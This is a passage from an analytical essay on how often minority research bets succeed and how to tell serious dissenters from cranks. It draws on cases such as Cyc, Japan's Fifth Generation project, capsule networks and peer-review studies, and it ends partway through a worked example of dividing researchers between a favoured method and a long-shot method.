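Suppose 1,000 researchers each make one minority bet, and 5% of the bets succeed. All 50 researchers who succeed have conviction, because anyone without it gives up too early. But about 902 of the 950 who fail (95%) have it too. Only 50 of the roughly 952 researchers with conviction succeed, so learning that someone has conviction raises their chance of success from 5% to only about 5.2%.

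Everyone who succeeds in this example has conviction, so a biographer of the winners could fairly call it essential. But conviction is nearly useless for picking winners, because almost everyone has it.

The 5% is an assumption. Nobody has counted AI's minority bets, and any count would depend on where one looked. Histories of the field include too many winners. A survey of today's dissenters can include too few because, as a commenter on the essay *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* points out, contrarians who are articulate and correct win people over, and their position stops looking contrarian. Suppose 20 new bets appear each year and one of them is true. If a true bet takes 10 years to win acceptance and a false one keeps its backers for 30, then at any time 10 true bets and 570 false ones are current. Fewer than 2% of current bets are then true, although 5% of new ones are. If people instead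 abandon false bets after five years, the share rises to almost 10%.

### Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Douglas Lenat was one of the most admired young researchers in AI when he started Cyc in 1984. His doctoral program, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and it rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. His next program, Eurisko, designed fleets that won a space-battle game tournament two years in a row. Both programs ran out of interesting discoveries, and Lenat concluded that a machine needs a large store of common sense before it can learn much by itself. He planned for Cyc's staff to write this knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic, until the system could learn on its own by reading ordinary text.

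The 1985 plan for Cyc was to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, which Lenat's team thought would take 150 person-years. In 1990 he still expected Cyc to be ready to learn for itself by 1995. By the mid-1990s, according to his article *CYC*, the project had taken a person-century of work and had about a million handmade axioms. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that after 31 years it was "finally ready to go to work". According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Cyc eventually reached 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. His company survived, but its known products did much the same work as ordinary expert systems and database software.

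Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. Marcus argues that we still need to do what Lenat attempted, which was to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. This defends Lenat's goal better than his method. He bet that people must supply common sense by hand before a machine can learn from reading. That looks wrong, because language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from reading alone, though their common sense still has gaps.

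Cyc's first sponsor was a consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. The project was a bet on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws inferences from them. It planned to build machines with many processors drawing inferences at once. It chose the language Prolog, while most American AI researchers used Lisp. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

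Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built the machines they had planned. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by a Japanese computing society, lists five models, one with 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest of its kind in the world. But a June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that its technology was not what Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered to give the software away. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, remarked that critics had called it too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

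Some assessments were kinder. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the original plan was as relevant as it had been in 1982, and most admired how Japan had gathered experts and built a consensus around it. The *Times* also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. But the project failed to meet its goal, which Shapiro (1992) had described at the start as developing hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade.

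The project is a doubtful example of a minority bet, though, because American companies feared it rather than dismissing it, and the *Times* wrote that its technical path had seemed a wise choice in 1982. It shows that bets with powerful support can also fail. To know whether minority bets are unusually risky, we would also need the failure rate of mainstream bets, which nobody has calculated either.

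### Hawkins and Hinton

Jeff Hawkins had already succeeded in another field by designing the PalmPilot handheld computer. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that a single learning algorithm, repeated across the cortex, performs most of the brain's cognitive functions, and that AI researchers should copy it. The following year he co-founded Numenta to develop his version, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), which learns sequences of patterns and predicts what comes next. Numenta found some customers for software that monitors computer networks, while deep learning took over vision and speech. In 2024 Numenta started an open-source project based on a later version of the theory. The bet remains open after two decades, but HTM has had little effect on machine learning.

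*Even when contrarians win, they lose*, a forum post about Hawkins, argues that he was partly right all the same. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, credits him with publicising the idea of a single learning algorithm. Ng said the idea had pushed him, as a young researcher, towards work that might lead to general AI. The post takes its title from Robin Hanson, who argues that when a contrarian view wins, the credit tends to go to more conventional people who adopt it later.

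Hawkins is a weak example of this. Neuroscientists already knew the idea, and the post accepts that deep learning would have happened without him. His distinctive contribution was HTM, which one commenter who had followed his work thought relied on simplifying assumptions that made it hard to extend beyond vision. Another said that dozens of other methods were more powerful. Hawkins deserves credit for spreading a promising idea, and Ng gave him some, but the field had little reason to credit him with the methods that worked.

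Another, more useful lesson from the post is that a plan with several necessary parts can fail even if its author is right about one of them and everyone else is wrong. Suppose an outsider in 2005 saw a 60% chance that the brain relies mainly on one learning algorithm, a 10% chance that HTM captures that algorithm if so, and a 50% chance that Numenta could then make it work before rivals found something better. The whole plan would have a 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3%, chance of success, so the outsider could think Hawkins was probably right about the brain and still expect Numenta to fail.

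Hinton's bet on capsule networks is the hardest case for anyone who judges ideas by the people behind them. He disliked pooling, the step in which a convolutional network summarises a small region of an image and discards the exact position of the features in it. In 2014, when nearly all the best vision systems used pooling, he called it "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster".

A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents the pose, such as position and tilt. A capsule that detects a nose and one that detects a mouth each use learned weights to predict the pose of the whole face. Over several rounds, the network strengthens the connections to the face capsule from parts whose predictions agree. If the nose and mouth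 are in the wrong places, their predictions disagree and the network should not report a face.

Capsule networks did well at first on digits. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported an error rate of 0.25% on the standard digit collection, against 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network built for comparison. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% for capsules and 8.1% for the convolutional network. On small colour photographs, however, seven capsule networks averaged together had an error rate of 10.6%, when the best conventional networks were at about 3%. The repeated rounds also made capsules slow on the available hardware. Vision researchers later adopted transformers, the networks behind most language models, and capsules never became a standard method.

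Slow hardware may have hidden the merits of capsules, as it hid those of deep networks before 2012, so we can't call them refuted. But they have not succeeded, even though Hinton brought more prestige to them than he had ever brought to neural networks. As with his earlier bet on the Boltzmann machine, an outsider could not have predicted the outcome from anything about Hinton himself.

### What happens to rejected papers

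A handful of stories cannot provide a base rate. Peer review offers larger samples, and some studies have followed the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). The rejected papers generally received fewer citations, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

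These journals reject most submissions, so their rejection of all 14 papers is poor evidence that editors are biased against outstanding work. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* calculates that if each of the 14 had the same 6.2% chance of acceptance as any other submission, the journals would reject all of them about 40% of the time. All 14 were eventually published, so it is fairer to compare them with the roughly 810 submissions that were published somewhere. These journals accepted nearly 8% of those, which lowers the chance of rejecting all 14 to about a third.

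This result is better evidence that the journals aren't especially good at recognising future top papers. If they had accepted such papers at three times the usual rate, they would have had only about a 3% chance of rejecting all 14. Siler and colleagues chose to count the top 14 after seeing the data, which also makes the result look more striking than it is.

Bloom (2014) replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* as executive editor of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals. She pointed out that editors choose papers that will interest their readers, while reviewers judge whether the work is sound, and that the *BMJ* does not try to choose papers that will be cited. An editor could reject an excellent laboratory study because it has little to offer practising doctors, and that rejection would not be evidence about whether the study's claims are true.

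Other fields show the same general pattern. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology, rejected manuscripts later received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers published in a journal of social simulation averaged 34.4 citations, while papers it had rejected averaged 13.7 when they appeared in other journals. Publication in a prestigious journal may itself attract citations, but that can't explain the whole difference. In a study of economics journals that Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?*, reviewers' recommendations predicted citations even among rejected papers.

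Many great papers have been rejected at some point, but so have most bad ones, and rejection by a very selective journal is only weak evidence against a paper. A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that *Science* accepted 6.1% of submissions over five years, and that its editors rejected about 83% before peer review. If *Science* accepts important papers three times as often as others, it still rejects about 82% of them, compared with 94% of the rest. Rejection then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.87 and lowers a 5% chance that a paper is important to about 4.4%.

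*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) measures novelty directly, which is useful because rejected papers are not necessarily unusual ones. The study covers about a million articles from 2001 and counts an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together. It gives more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 11% of the articles were novel by this measure, and the study calls an article "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

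In their VoxEU summary, they report that highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations in their field and year. In their first three years, these articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and their later success came from citations in other fields. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited.

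This is good evidence that short-term citation counts undervalue unusual work. It only weakly supports any particular unusual idea, because 40% higher odds raise the chance of a big hit from about 1% to about 1.4%. The measure also captures unusual combinations of sources, which don't have to involve disagreement. A paper that applies a standard statistical method to a new subject could score highly without being a minority bet.

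### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on the 2014 test, in which two independent committees judged the same 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

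Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from 2021 and got nearly the same result. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. A paper's chance of acceptance by one committee was about 23% overall, about 49% if the other committee had accepted it, and about 15% if the other had rejected it. A decision therefore carries some information, but authors can reasonably try again after a rejection.

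The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists. Authors overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, with a median estimate of about 70% when the conference accepted about 26%. Confidence in one's own rejected idea is therefore common even among people whose ideas are ordinary.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up what had become of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

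These experiments measure noise, which threatens minority bets less than a bias that all reviewers share. If both committees had been certain that neural networks were a dead end, they would have rejected the same papers, and this would have counted as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Reviewers' mistakes are better when they differ, because a good paper then has a chance with the next committee.

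None of these studies provides a success rate for minority bets. They count papers, but a bet such as Cyc or neural networks involves many papers over decades. Acceptance doesn't show whether a paper's view is in the minority, because reviewers may reject papers that support what most experts believe and accept papers that dispute it. A mistaken paper can be cited often, since citations measure attention. The studies also omit ideas that nobody wrote up or submitted.

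### Which cases to count

Even with perfect records, someone would have to decide which past cases resemble the bet in question. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. An outsider judging capsules in 2017 could have compared them with other new network designs that did well on handwritten digits, very few of which lasted. The outsider could also have compared them with attempts to make networks see more as people do, including convolutional networks, a great success, or with Hinton's other ideas, several of which had become standard tools. If the success rates in these classes were 1%, 10% and 30%, the choice of class alone could change the outsider's starting estimate thirtyfold.

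A narrow reference class of past bets fits the case better but contains fewer examples. If one of four similar bets succeeded, the observed success rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 81%. If five of 100 loosely similar bets succeeded, the interval is only about 2% to 11%, but those bets may have little in common with the one being judged.

Famous cases are a poor sample for estimating how often minority bets succeed. Of seven such bets, three succeeded (neural networks, end-to-end training and scaling) and four did not (Cyc, the Fifth Generation, Numenta and capsules), a success rate of 43%. But these bets are well known because they either succeeded or failed expensively. Thousands of minority ideas did neither, and including them would lower the rate sharply.

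How often minority bets fail also depends on the subject. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes giving up on contrarians after their arguments about sleep, medicine and education failed under scrutiny. One reader replied that contrarians had done well on AI, cryptocurrency and Covid. Both may be right about the cases they cite, but a poor record on medicine is weak evidence about a claim in machine learning.

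The failure rate also depends on when bets are judged and what counts as success. A long wait does not prove that a bet has failed. Cyc has had about four decades, but neural networks took 54 years to get from the perceptron paper to the 2012 ImageNet contest. If any lasting influence counts as success, Hawkins could qualify for inspiring Ng and the Fifth Generation for training engineers, and few bets would count as failures.

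It is usually safer to start with a broad class of bets, because its members are harder to choose to suit a favourite idea. The special features of the case can then count as evidence, but only once. For example, if 5% of bets in the broad class succeed, and a distinguished backer with a working demonstration has a likelihood ratio of four, the estimate rises to 17%. Someone who starts with the narrower class of bets that have both features should already be at 17%. Applying the ratio again would raise the estimate to 46% without any new evidence.

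## Telling a serious dissenter from a crank

Most people who reject their field's consensus are wrong, and nobody has time to study every claim they make. A dissenter's conviction doesn't help in choosing which claims to examine. It is easier to judge whether dissenters respond to evidence than whether they are right, and a few observable signals provide weak evidence of both.

### Conduct rather than conclusions

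A crank is a dissenter whose claims do not respond to evidence or to the field's known results. Working scientists use the related word "pseudoscientist" similarly. In Times Higher Education's *Who are you calling a pseudoscientist?*, the writer recalls asking scientists at social events to describe one. The most common answer was a colleague rather than an astrologer or a creationist. This colleague had published a "crazy result" and refused to correct it, however often others pointed out the error.

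Baez's *The Crackpot Index* is a half-joking way to score revolutionary claims in physics. A statement that almost everyone agrees is false adds 1 point, and sticking to it despite careful correction adds 5. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any concrete, testable predictions. But many of the other items concern manner. Suggesting that one deserves a Nobel Prize adds 20 points, and so does bringing up past ridicule, "real or imagined". Hinton could have scored 40 points on those two items alone. Dissenters who turn out to be right have often been ridiculed, so complaints about ridicule do little to distinguish them from cranks.

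*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) lists what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for when he has ten minutes or less to decide whether a long solution to a famous problem is worth reading. One sign is a conflict with a known impossibility theorem that the solution never mentions. Another is an argument that would prove too much. For example, 3SAT and 2SAT are two versions of a logic puzzle, and 2SAT has a known fast method. If a proof that 3SAT has no fast method would work equally well for 2SAT, it must contain a mistake, and a reader can know this without finding the mistake.

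Aaronson's crudest sign that a claimed breakthrough is wrong is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. He estimated that this test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though anyone can learn TeX. He also admits that a correct paper can fail some of his ten tests and that a wrong one can pass them all. Experts also disagree about which papers pass. One commenter argued that a celebrated paper, which gave a fast and certain way to tell whether a number is prime, failed three of the tests, but Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it when he first read it. The signs are therefore most useful to people who already know the field. Outsiders can now ask for a proof that a computer can check, an option Aaronson thought unrealistic in 2008.

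A preprint prompted the list by claiming a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. The claim was wrong, but Aaronson calls the author a serious mathematician, above all because he retracted it as soon as the bug came to light. Other professionals have made similar mistakes. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) mentions the German mathematician Gerhard Opfer, whose claimed solution to the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about number sequences, soon appeared to be unsound.

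Qualifications are an unreliable guide in physics too. For *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) interviewed physicists outside the mainstream and attended their conferences. At one 2014 conference, at least nine of the 23 listed presenters had doctorates in physics or a related subject. The group stood apart in its attitude to other people's work, announcing that it accepted no authorities in science except logic and empirical data. Collins and colleagues call this "pathological individualism", because anyone who followed it literally could never rely on another person's measurements. The speakers each promoted a separate theory and shared little except their opposition to mainstream physics. The neural network groups of the 2000s also rejected the majority's view, but they tested their methods on the same public datasets as everyone else.

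Collins and colleagues also count it against a claim if it is "past its sell-by date", meaning that scientists have stopped arguing about it. They apply this to university parapsychology, which has careful experiments and peer-reviewed journals but has gone a very long time without a breakthrough. This criterion depends more on other scientists' interest than on the dissenter, and it would have counted against continental drift. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, reports that hardly anyone published on drift between 1930 and 1960, yet it became the mainstream view around 1967.

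A serious dissenter can be wrong. Other physicists rejected Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, but Collins and colleagues still regard him as a scientist rather than a crank, because he tried to preserve as much existing physics as he could. A crank can be right by accident. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, imagines someone who accepts it because it would be cool if there were a world where Jesus is Batman. If the interpretation is correct, this person holds a true belief for no good reason.

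The label should therefore apply to a person, not a theory. Gradowski points out that honest researchers can pursue an idea even if people with dubious motives have spread it. She wants scientists to tolerate even the wildest fringe theories, and cites cases in which dismissing one delayed a discovery. For example, sailors reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, but scientists attributed the reports to hallucination until old satellite images confirmed them in 2005. But her cases are theories that turned out to be right, so we can't tell from them how often tolerating a fringe theory would lead to a discovery.

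### Eight signals and their failures

A signal helps pick winners only if it is more common among bets that succeed than among those that fail. Nobody has measured this for any of the eight signals below, so the verdicts are judgments from a few cases. Each signal also appeared, at least on the surface, in one or more bets that failed.

| Signal | A winner that showed it | A failure that also showed it | Verdict |
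|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the majority's case | LeCun on support vector machines | Hinton on capsules | Weak in favour; its absence counts heavily against |
| Specific forecasts that could fail | The 2020 scaling law | Cyc's 1985 timetable | Strong, but only after a surprising forecast comes true |
| Results that improve with resources | Deep Speech | Cyc, if one counts assertions | Strong if rivals improve less on the same task |
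| A working niche application | LeCun's cheque reader | Numenta's monitoring software | Modest |
| Critics who grow more interested on inspection | The 2012 ImageNet network | The graph isomorphism preprint | Fairly strong once they have finished checking |
| An explanation of why the majority errs | LeCun on small datasets | Fringe physicists on careers and dogma | Weak unless someone can test it |
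| Public correction of mistakes | LeCun on pretraining | The graph isomorphism preprint | Strong against being a crank, weak for being right |
| Personal cost | Neural network researchers | Lenat | Close to worthless |

Dissenters who can state the majority's case well have probably looked for its weak points. LeCun knew what convexity guaranteed and admitted that he had no comparable theory for neural networks. But Hinton understood convolutional networks as well as anyone when he called pooling a mistake, and his capsules still didn't replace them. Ignorance of the majority's case is stronger evidence against a dissenter than mastery of it is in their favor, because someone who has never heard of an impossibility theorem is unlikely to have found a way around it.

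Dissenters who make specific forecasts deserve credit for being willing to be proved wrong, even if the forecasts fail. Lenat's forecasts were specific enough that outsiders could see by 1995 that Cyc was in trouble. The scaling law gained much more credibility from its forecast, which was risky and came true.

If a lack of data or computing power is holding an approach back, supplying more should help. Deep Speech gained much more from extra data than its pipeline rival. Cyc's store of assertions grew with its budget, but the size of that store measures what people put into the system, not what the system could do. Most methods improve somewhat when people spend more on them, so the comparison with rivals matters too.

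A paying customer is good evidence that a method does something useful, but weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere, because the niche may suit it unusually well. It was reasonable to doubt that the methods behind LeCun's digit reader and Numenta's monitoring software would work elsewhere, but so far only LeCun's has done so.

Hostile experts have the most reason to find a flaw, so their growing interest should count as some evidence for a claim. After the 2012 ImageNet contest, sceptical vision researchers checked the result and ended up using the method. The graph isomorphism preprint also attracted keen interest. László Babai, an expert on the problem, set everything else aside to study it, and Aaronson heard from three of his readers that it looked good. Interest at that stage mostly shows that a claim would be important if true. Critics who looked closely and lost interest are evidence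 too, but a dissenter is unlikely to mention them.

If thousands of capable people are wrong, there should be a reason. LeCun's explanation was that their datasets were too small to show what networks could do, and other researchers could test that by building larger datasets. A member of a fringe physics group told Collins and colleagues that engineers find it easier to question the Big Bang because their careers don't depend on the dogma. That may be true of some physicists, but a dissenter could make the same complaint about any profession, whether or not the profession was wrong.

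Correcting mistakes in public is a strong sign that a dissenter is not a crank. Aaronson's *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* lists errors in his own published work, and he had earlier admitted four others. LeCun likewise recorded the move away from unsupervised pretraining in his own slides. Such corrections are a reason to trust what people say about their evidence, but a much weaker reason to believe their next claim.

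People who give up money or status for an idea are probably sincere, but so are many people who are wrong. Lenat, for example, worked on Cyc for nearly four decades. How much dissenters give up also depends on their circumstances. The average age in an online database of dissident scientists was 65, about twenty years above the average for permanent physics staff at British universities, and Collins and colleagues point out that retired scientists have no career left to risk. Having less to lose doesn't make their views any less likely to be true.

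### Lakatos on predicting and explaining away

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a line of work by how it develops over time. He described a research programme as having a "hard core" of claims that its backers refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) uses the example of Newton's physics, whose hard core is the laws of motion and gravitation. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers keep the laws and look for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it.

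This looks like the behaviour of a crank. Karl Popper, another philosopher, had argued that scientists should say in advance what result would make them abandon a theory. Lakatos thought this too strict, because good scientists often keep a theory that conflicts with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives Copernicus as an example. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Nobody managed to detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but the astronomers who had accepted his theory without that evidence were right.

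Lakatos therefore looked at what happens after a theory runs into trouble. In a progressive programme, each new version predicts facts that neither the previous version nor any rival predicted, and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, on schedule, after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, backers change their assumptions only to fit what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. After it happened in Russia instead, Marxists came up with an explanation.

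Bayes' rule shows why a prediction made before an event can be stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Someone who can explain any outcome would have an explanation whether or not their theory was true, so the explanation has a likelihood ratio close to one. If a prediction comes true when rivals expected it to fail, its ratio is high.

By Lakatos's standard, the neural network programme was progressive by 2012, while Cyc had been degenerating for years. The hard core of the neural network programme was the claim that learned features would beat designed ones. LeCun's complaint that there was too little data changed only the protective belt, but it implied that networks would win on a much larger dataset, and a network did so in 2012. Cyc's hard core was the claim that AI needed handwritten common sense. The project kept missing its deadlines, and language models later managed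 without handwritten knowledge.

The test is better at showing how a bet is doing than at predicting how it will end, so it is less useful to an outsider deciding when to give up on one. Lakatos thought new programmes might need decades to produce any predictions, and that degenerating ones could recover. He thought backers could honestly stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept the record of its failures public. Neural networks would have looked fairly degenerate in 1975, when no method for training several layers was widely known.

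### Combining signals

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 minority bets (5%) will come true, and that a certain signal appears in 80% of the winners and 20% of the losers. Then 40 winners and 190 losers show it. Someone who knows only that a bet has the signal should give it a 40 in 230 chance of coming true, or about 17%.

A second signal that is just as informative raises the chance of winning from 17% to about 46% if it is independent of the first, meaning that among winners, and separately among losers, having one signal doesn't make the other more likely. It then appears in 80% of the 40 winners and 20% of the 190 losers, which leaves 32 winners and 38 losers. If the second signal merely repeats the first, all 230 bets have it and the chance stays at 17%.

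Most real pairs of signals are somewhere in between. If the second signal appears in 90% of the winners that already have the first and 60% of the losers that do, 36 winners and 114 losers have both, so the chance of winning with both signals is 24%. A dissenter who has mastered the majority's case can usually also offer an explanation of the majority's error, so the second signal adds little to the first. A niche application and improving results may likewise come from the same project.

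A missing signal is also evidence. In the example, 10 winners and 760 losers lack the first signal, so a bet without it has only a 1.3% chance of winning. People who promote a bet tend to list only the signals it has.

The 80% and 20% figures are invented, and most of the signals in the table are probably weaker than they imply. Four independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 5% chance to about 21%. That can justify a closer look at the argument, which no combination of signals can replace.

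### The correct contrarian cluster

In 2009, Yudkowsky proposed judging dissenters by their opinions on other questions. He expected contrarian views to correlate, so that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center would be more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He hoped to find a smaller group of contrarians who dissent because they reason well, which he called the "correct contrarian cluster".

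To find contrarians who tend to be right, Yudkowsky suggested polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views, with a few he considered beyond doubt as anchors: there is no God, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and "zombies", physical duplicates of people that lack consciousness, are impossible. He would then see what else the people who held all three views believed. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to think cold fusion was real, he would look into cold fusion more deeply. One could also ask a thousand economists about many-worlds and see whether those who accept it make different economic forecasts from the rest.

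Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running such a poll, and he preferred to examine the arguments themselves where possible. The main objection is that the judge decides which answers count as correct. One commenter asked how many-worlds could be beyond doubt if many people who understand the mathematics reject it. The reply was that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be easy. But a judge who thinks many-worlds is false will choose the opposite anchor and find a different cluster with just as much confidence. A judge with an independent 80% chance of being right about each of three anchors has only a 51% chance of getting all three right. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. His anchors had more in common with each other than with a subject like diet, and he thought adding anchors from other subjects would make it much more likely that one was wrong.

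*Look for Lone Correct Contrarians* (Gram_Stone, 2016) gives an example of the method in use. Gram_Stone found a stranger's book reviews on Amazon and judged the reviewer unusually good at reaching correct, unpopular conclusions, because the two agreed about nuclear power, evolutionary psychology and much else. The reviewer turned out to have already bought a book of Yudkowsky's essays. Their agreement could equally come from similar tastes and reading, in which case they would share mistakes as well as insights. Publishing the anchor views makes agreement weaker evidence, as another commenter told Yudkowsky, because people who want to look clever can adopt them.

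Yudkowsky's record provides a small test. He holds all three anchor views, and in 2009 he gave the writer Gary Taubes's criticism of dietary science as an example of a strong contrarian case. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he lists his endorsement of Taubes's theories about obesity among the contrarian claims he had gotten "badly wrong". One mistake doesn't refute a statistical claim, but we would expect this kind of mistake if being right about physics and philosophy does little to make someone right about nutrition. Hinton was right about neural networks but wrong even in his forecast of how they would affect radiologists. Using anchor questions that have since been settled would stop the judge from choosing the answers, but it would amount to checking a person's forecasting record.

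### When institutions fail

*Inadequacy and Modesty* is the first chapter of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an outsider can expect to know better than an established institution. He starts with financial markets, where share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money from it, and their trades correct the price. Similarly, a $20 bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or stuck down, because otherwise one of the thousands of people passing by would have taken it.

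No such mechanism corrects a central bank. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors got no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it. The bank might still have been right, but if it was wrong, the mistake could last.

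Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. The people who decide may not be those who benefit. People who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know it. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone. Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agrees that an outsider can plausibly be right when bad incentives stop insiders from acting on what they know.

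Under a new governor, the Bank of Japan then tried the advice and set out to double the money supply. The economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an economy can recover for many reasons, and Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked. Nobel laureates, like him, had also criticised the bank. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky explains that he didn't work out the better policy himself but decided which economists to believe. He compares this to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. The case is therefore better support for choosing a side when experts disagree than for trusting a dissenter whom nearly all experts reject.

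The test is also easy to misuse, since nearly every institution has some bad incentives. Yudkowsky warns that a careless cynic could dismiss what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken. But trusting institutions too much also leads to odd conclusions. Slate Star Codex gives the example of arguing that American cities must already have the best public transport that makes economic sense, because otherwise some entrepreneur would have built something better and got rich.

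The test gives a mixed result for neural networks in 2005. Supervisors warned students off the subject and reviewers disliked it, so academic opinion could easily have stayed wrong. But companies could make money from a better recogniser, and they had found few uses for neural networks apart from reading cheques. An outsider had reason to discount the academics' view somewhat, but also had to explain why so few companies were using neural networks. The true explanation, a lack of data and computing power, was hard to confirm at the time.

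Even clear evidence that a field's institutions have failed helps a dissenter less than it may seem to, because it only weakens the case against the idea that comes from the experts' rejection. Suppose an outsider gives an idea a 20% chance of being true before hearing that the experts reject it. In a healthy field, where experts are ten times as likely to reject a false idea as a true one, their rejection lowers the chance to 2.4%. In a dysfunctional field, where they are only twice as likely to reject a false idea, it lowers the chance to 11%. If their opinion is worthless, the chance stays at 20%.

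## Backing an idea without believing it

Someone who gives an idea a 5% chance of being right doesn't believe it, but may still want somebody to work on it. It is one question how probable an idea is, and another how much effort a research community should spend on it. In 2005, critics could reasonably have thought neural networks were unlikely to succeed and still been wrong to warn every student off the subject.

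Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) uses the decline of phlogiston theory to illustrate the difference between believing a theory and working on it. The theory explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 lowered the theory's probability from 51% to 49% and raised that of Lavoisier's rival chemistry to 51%. If all chemists worked only on the more probable theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the result. Each would have a good reason, but no one would be left working on a theory that was still almost as likely to be true. Kitcher also thinks it was good that a few geologists kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent.

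### Twenty researchers and two methods

Kitcher works out the best division of effort for a problem that two methods might solve. He assumes that at most one method will succeed and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose there are 20 researchers, with n of them on the more promising method (the favourite) and m on the less promising one (the long shot). The chances of success are

favourite: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/5))

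long shot: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−m/5))

The 0.6 and 0.2 are each method's chance of success with unlimited staff. The part in brackets is the share of that chance that a group of a given size reaches. Five researchers reach 63% of it and ten reach 86%, because each additional researcher adds less than the one before. Since the methods can't both succeed, the community's chance of finding an answer is the sum of the two methods' chances.

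| On the favourite | On the long shot | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.71 |
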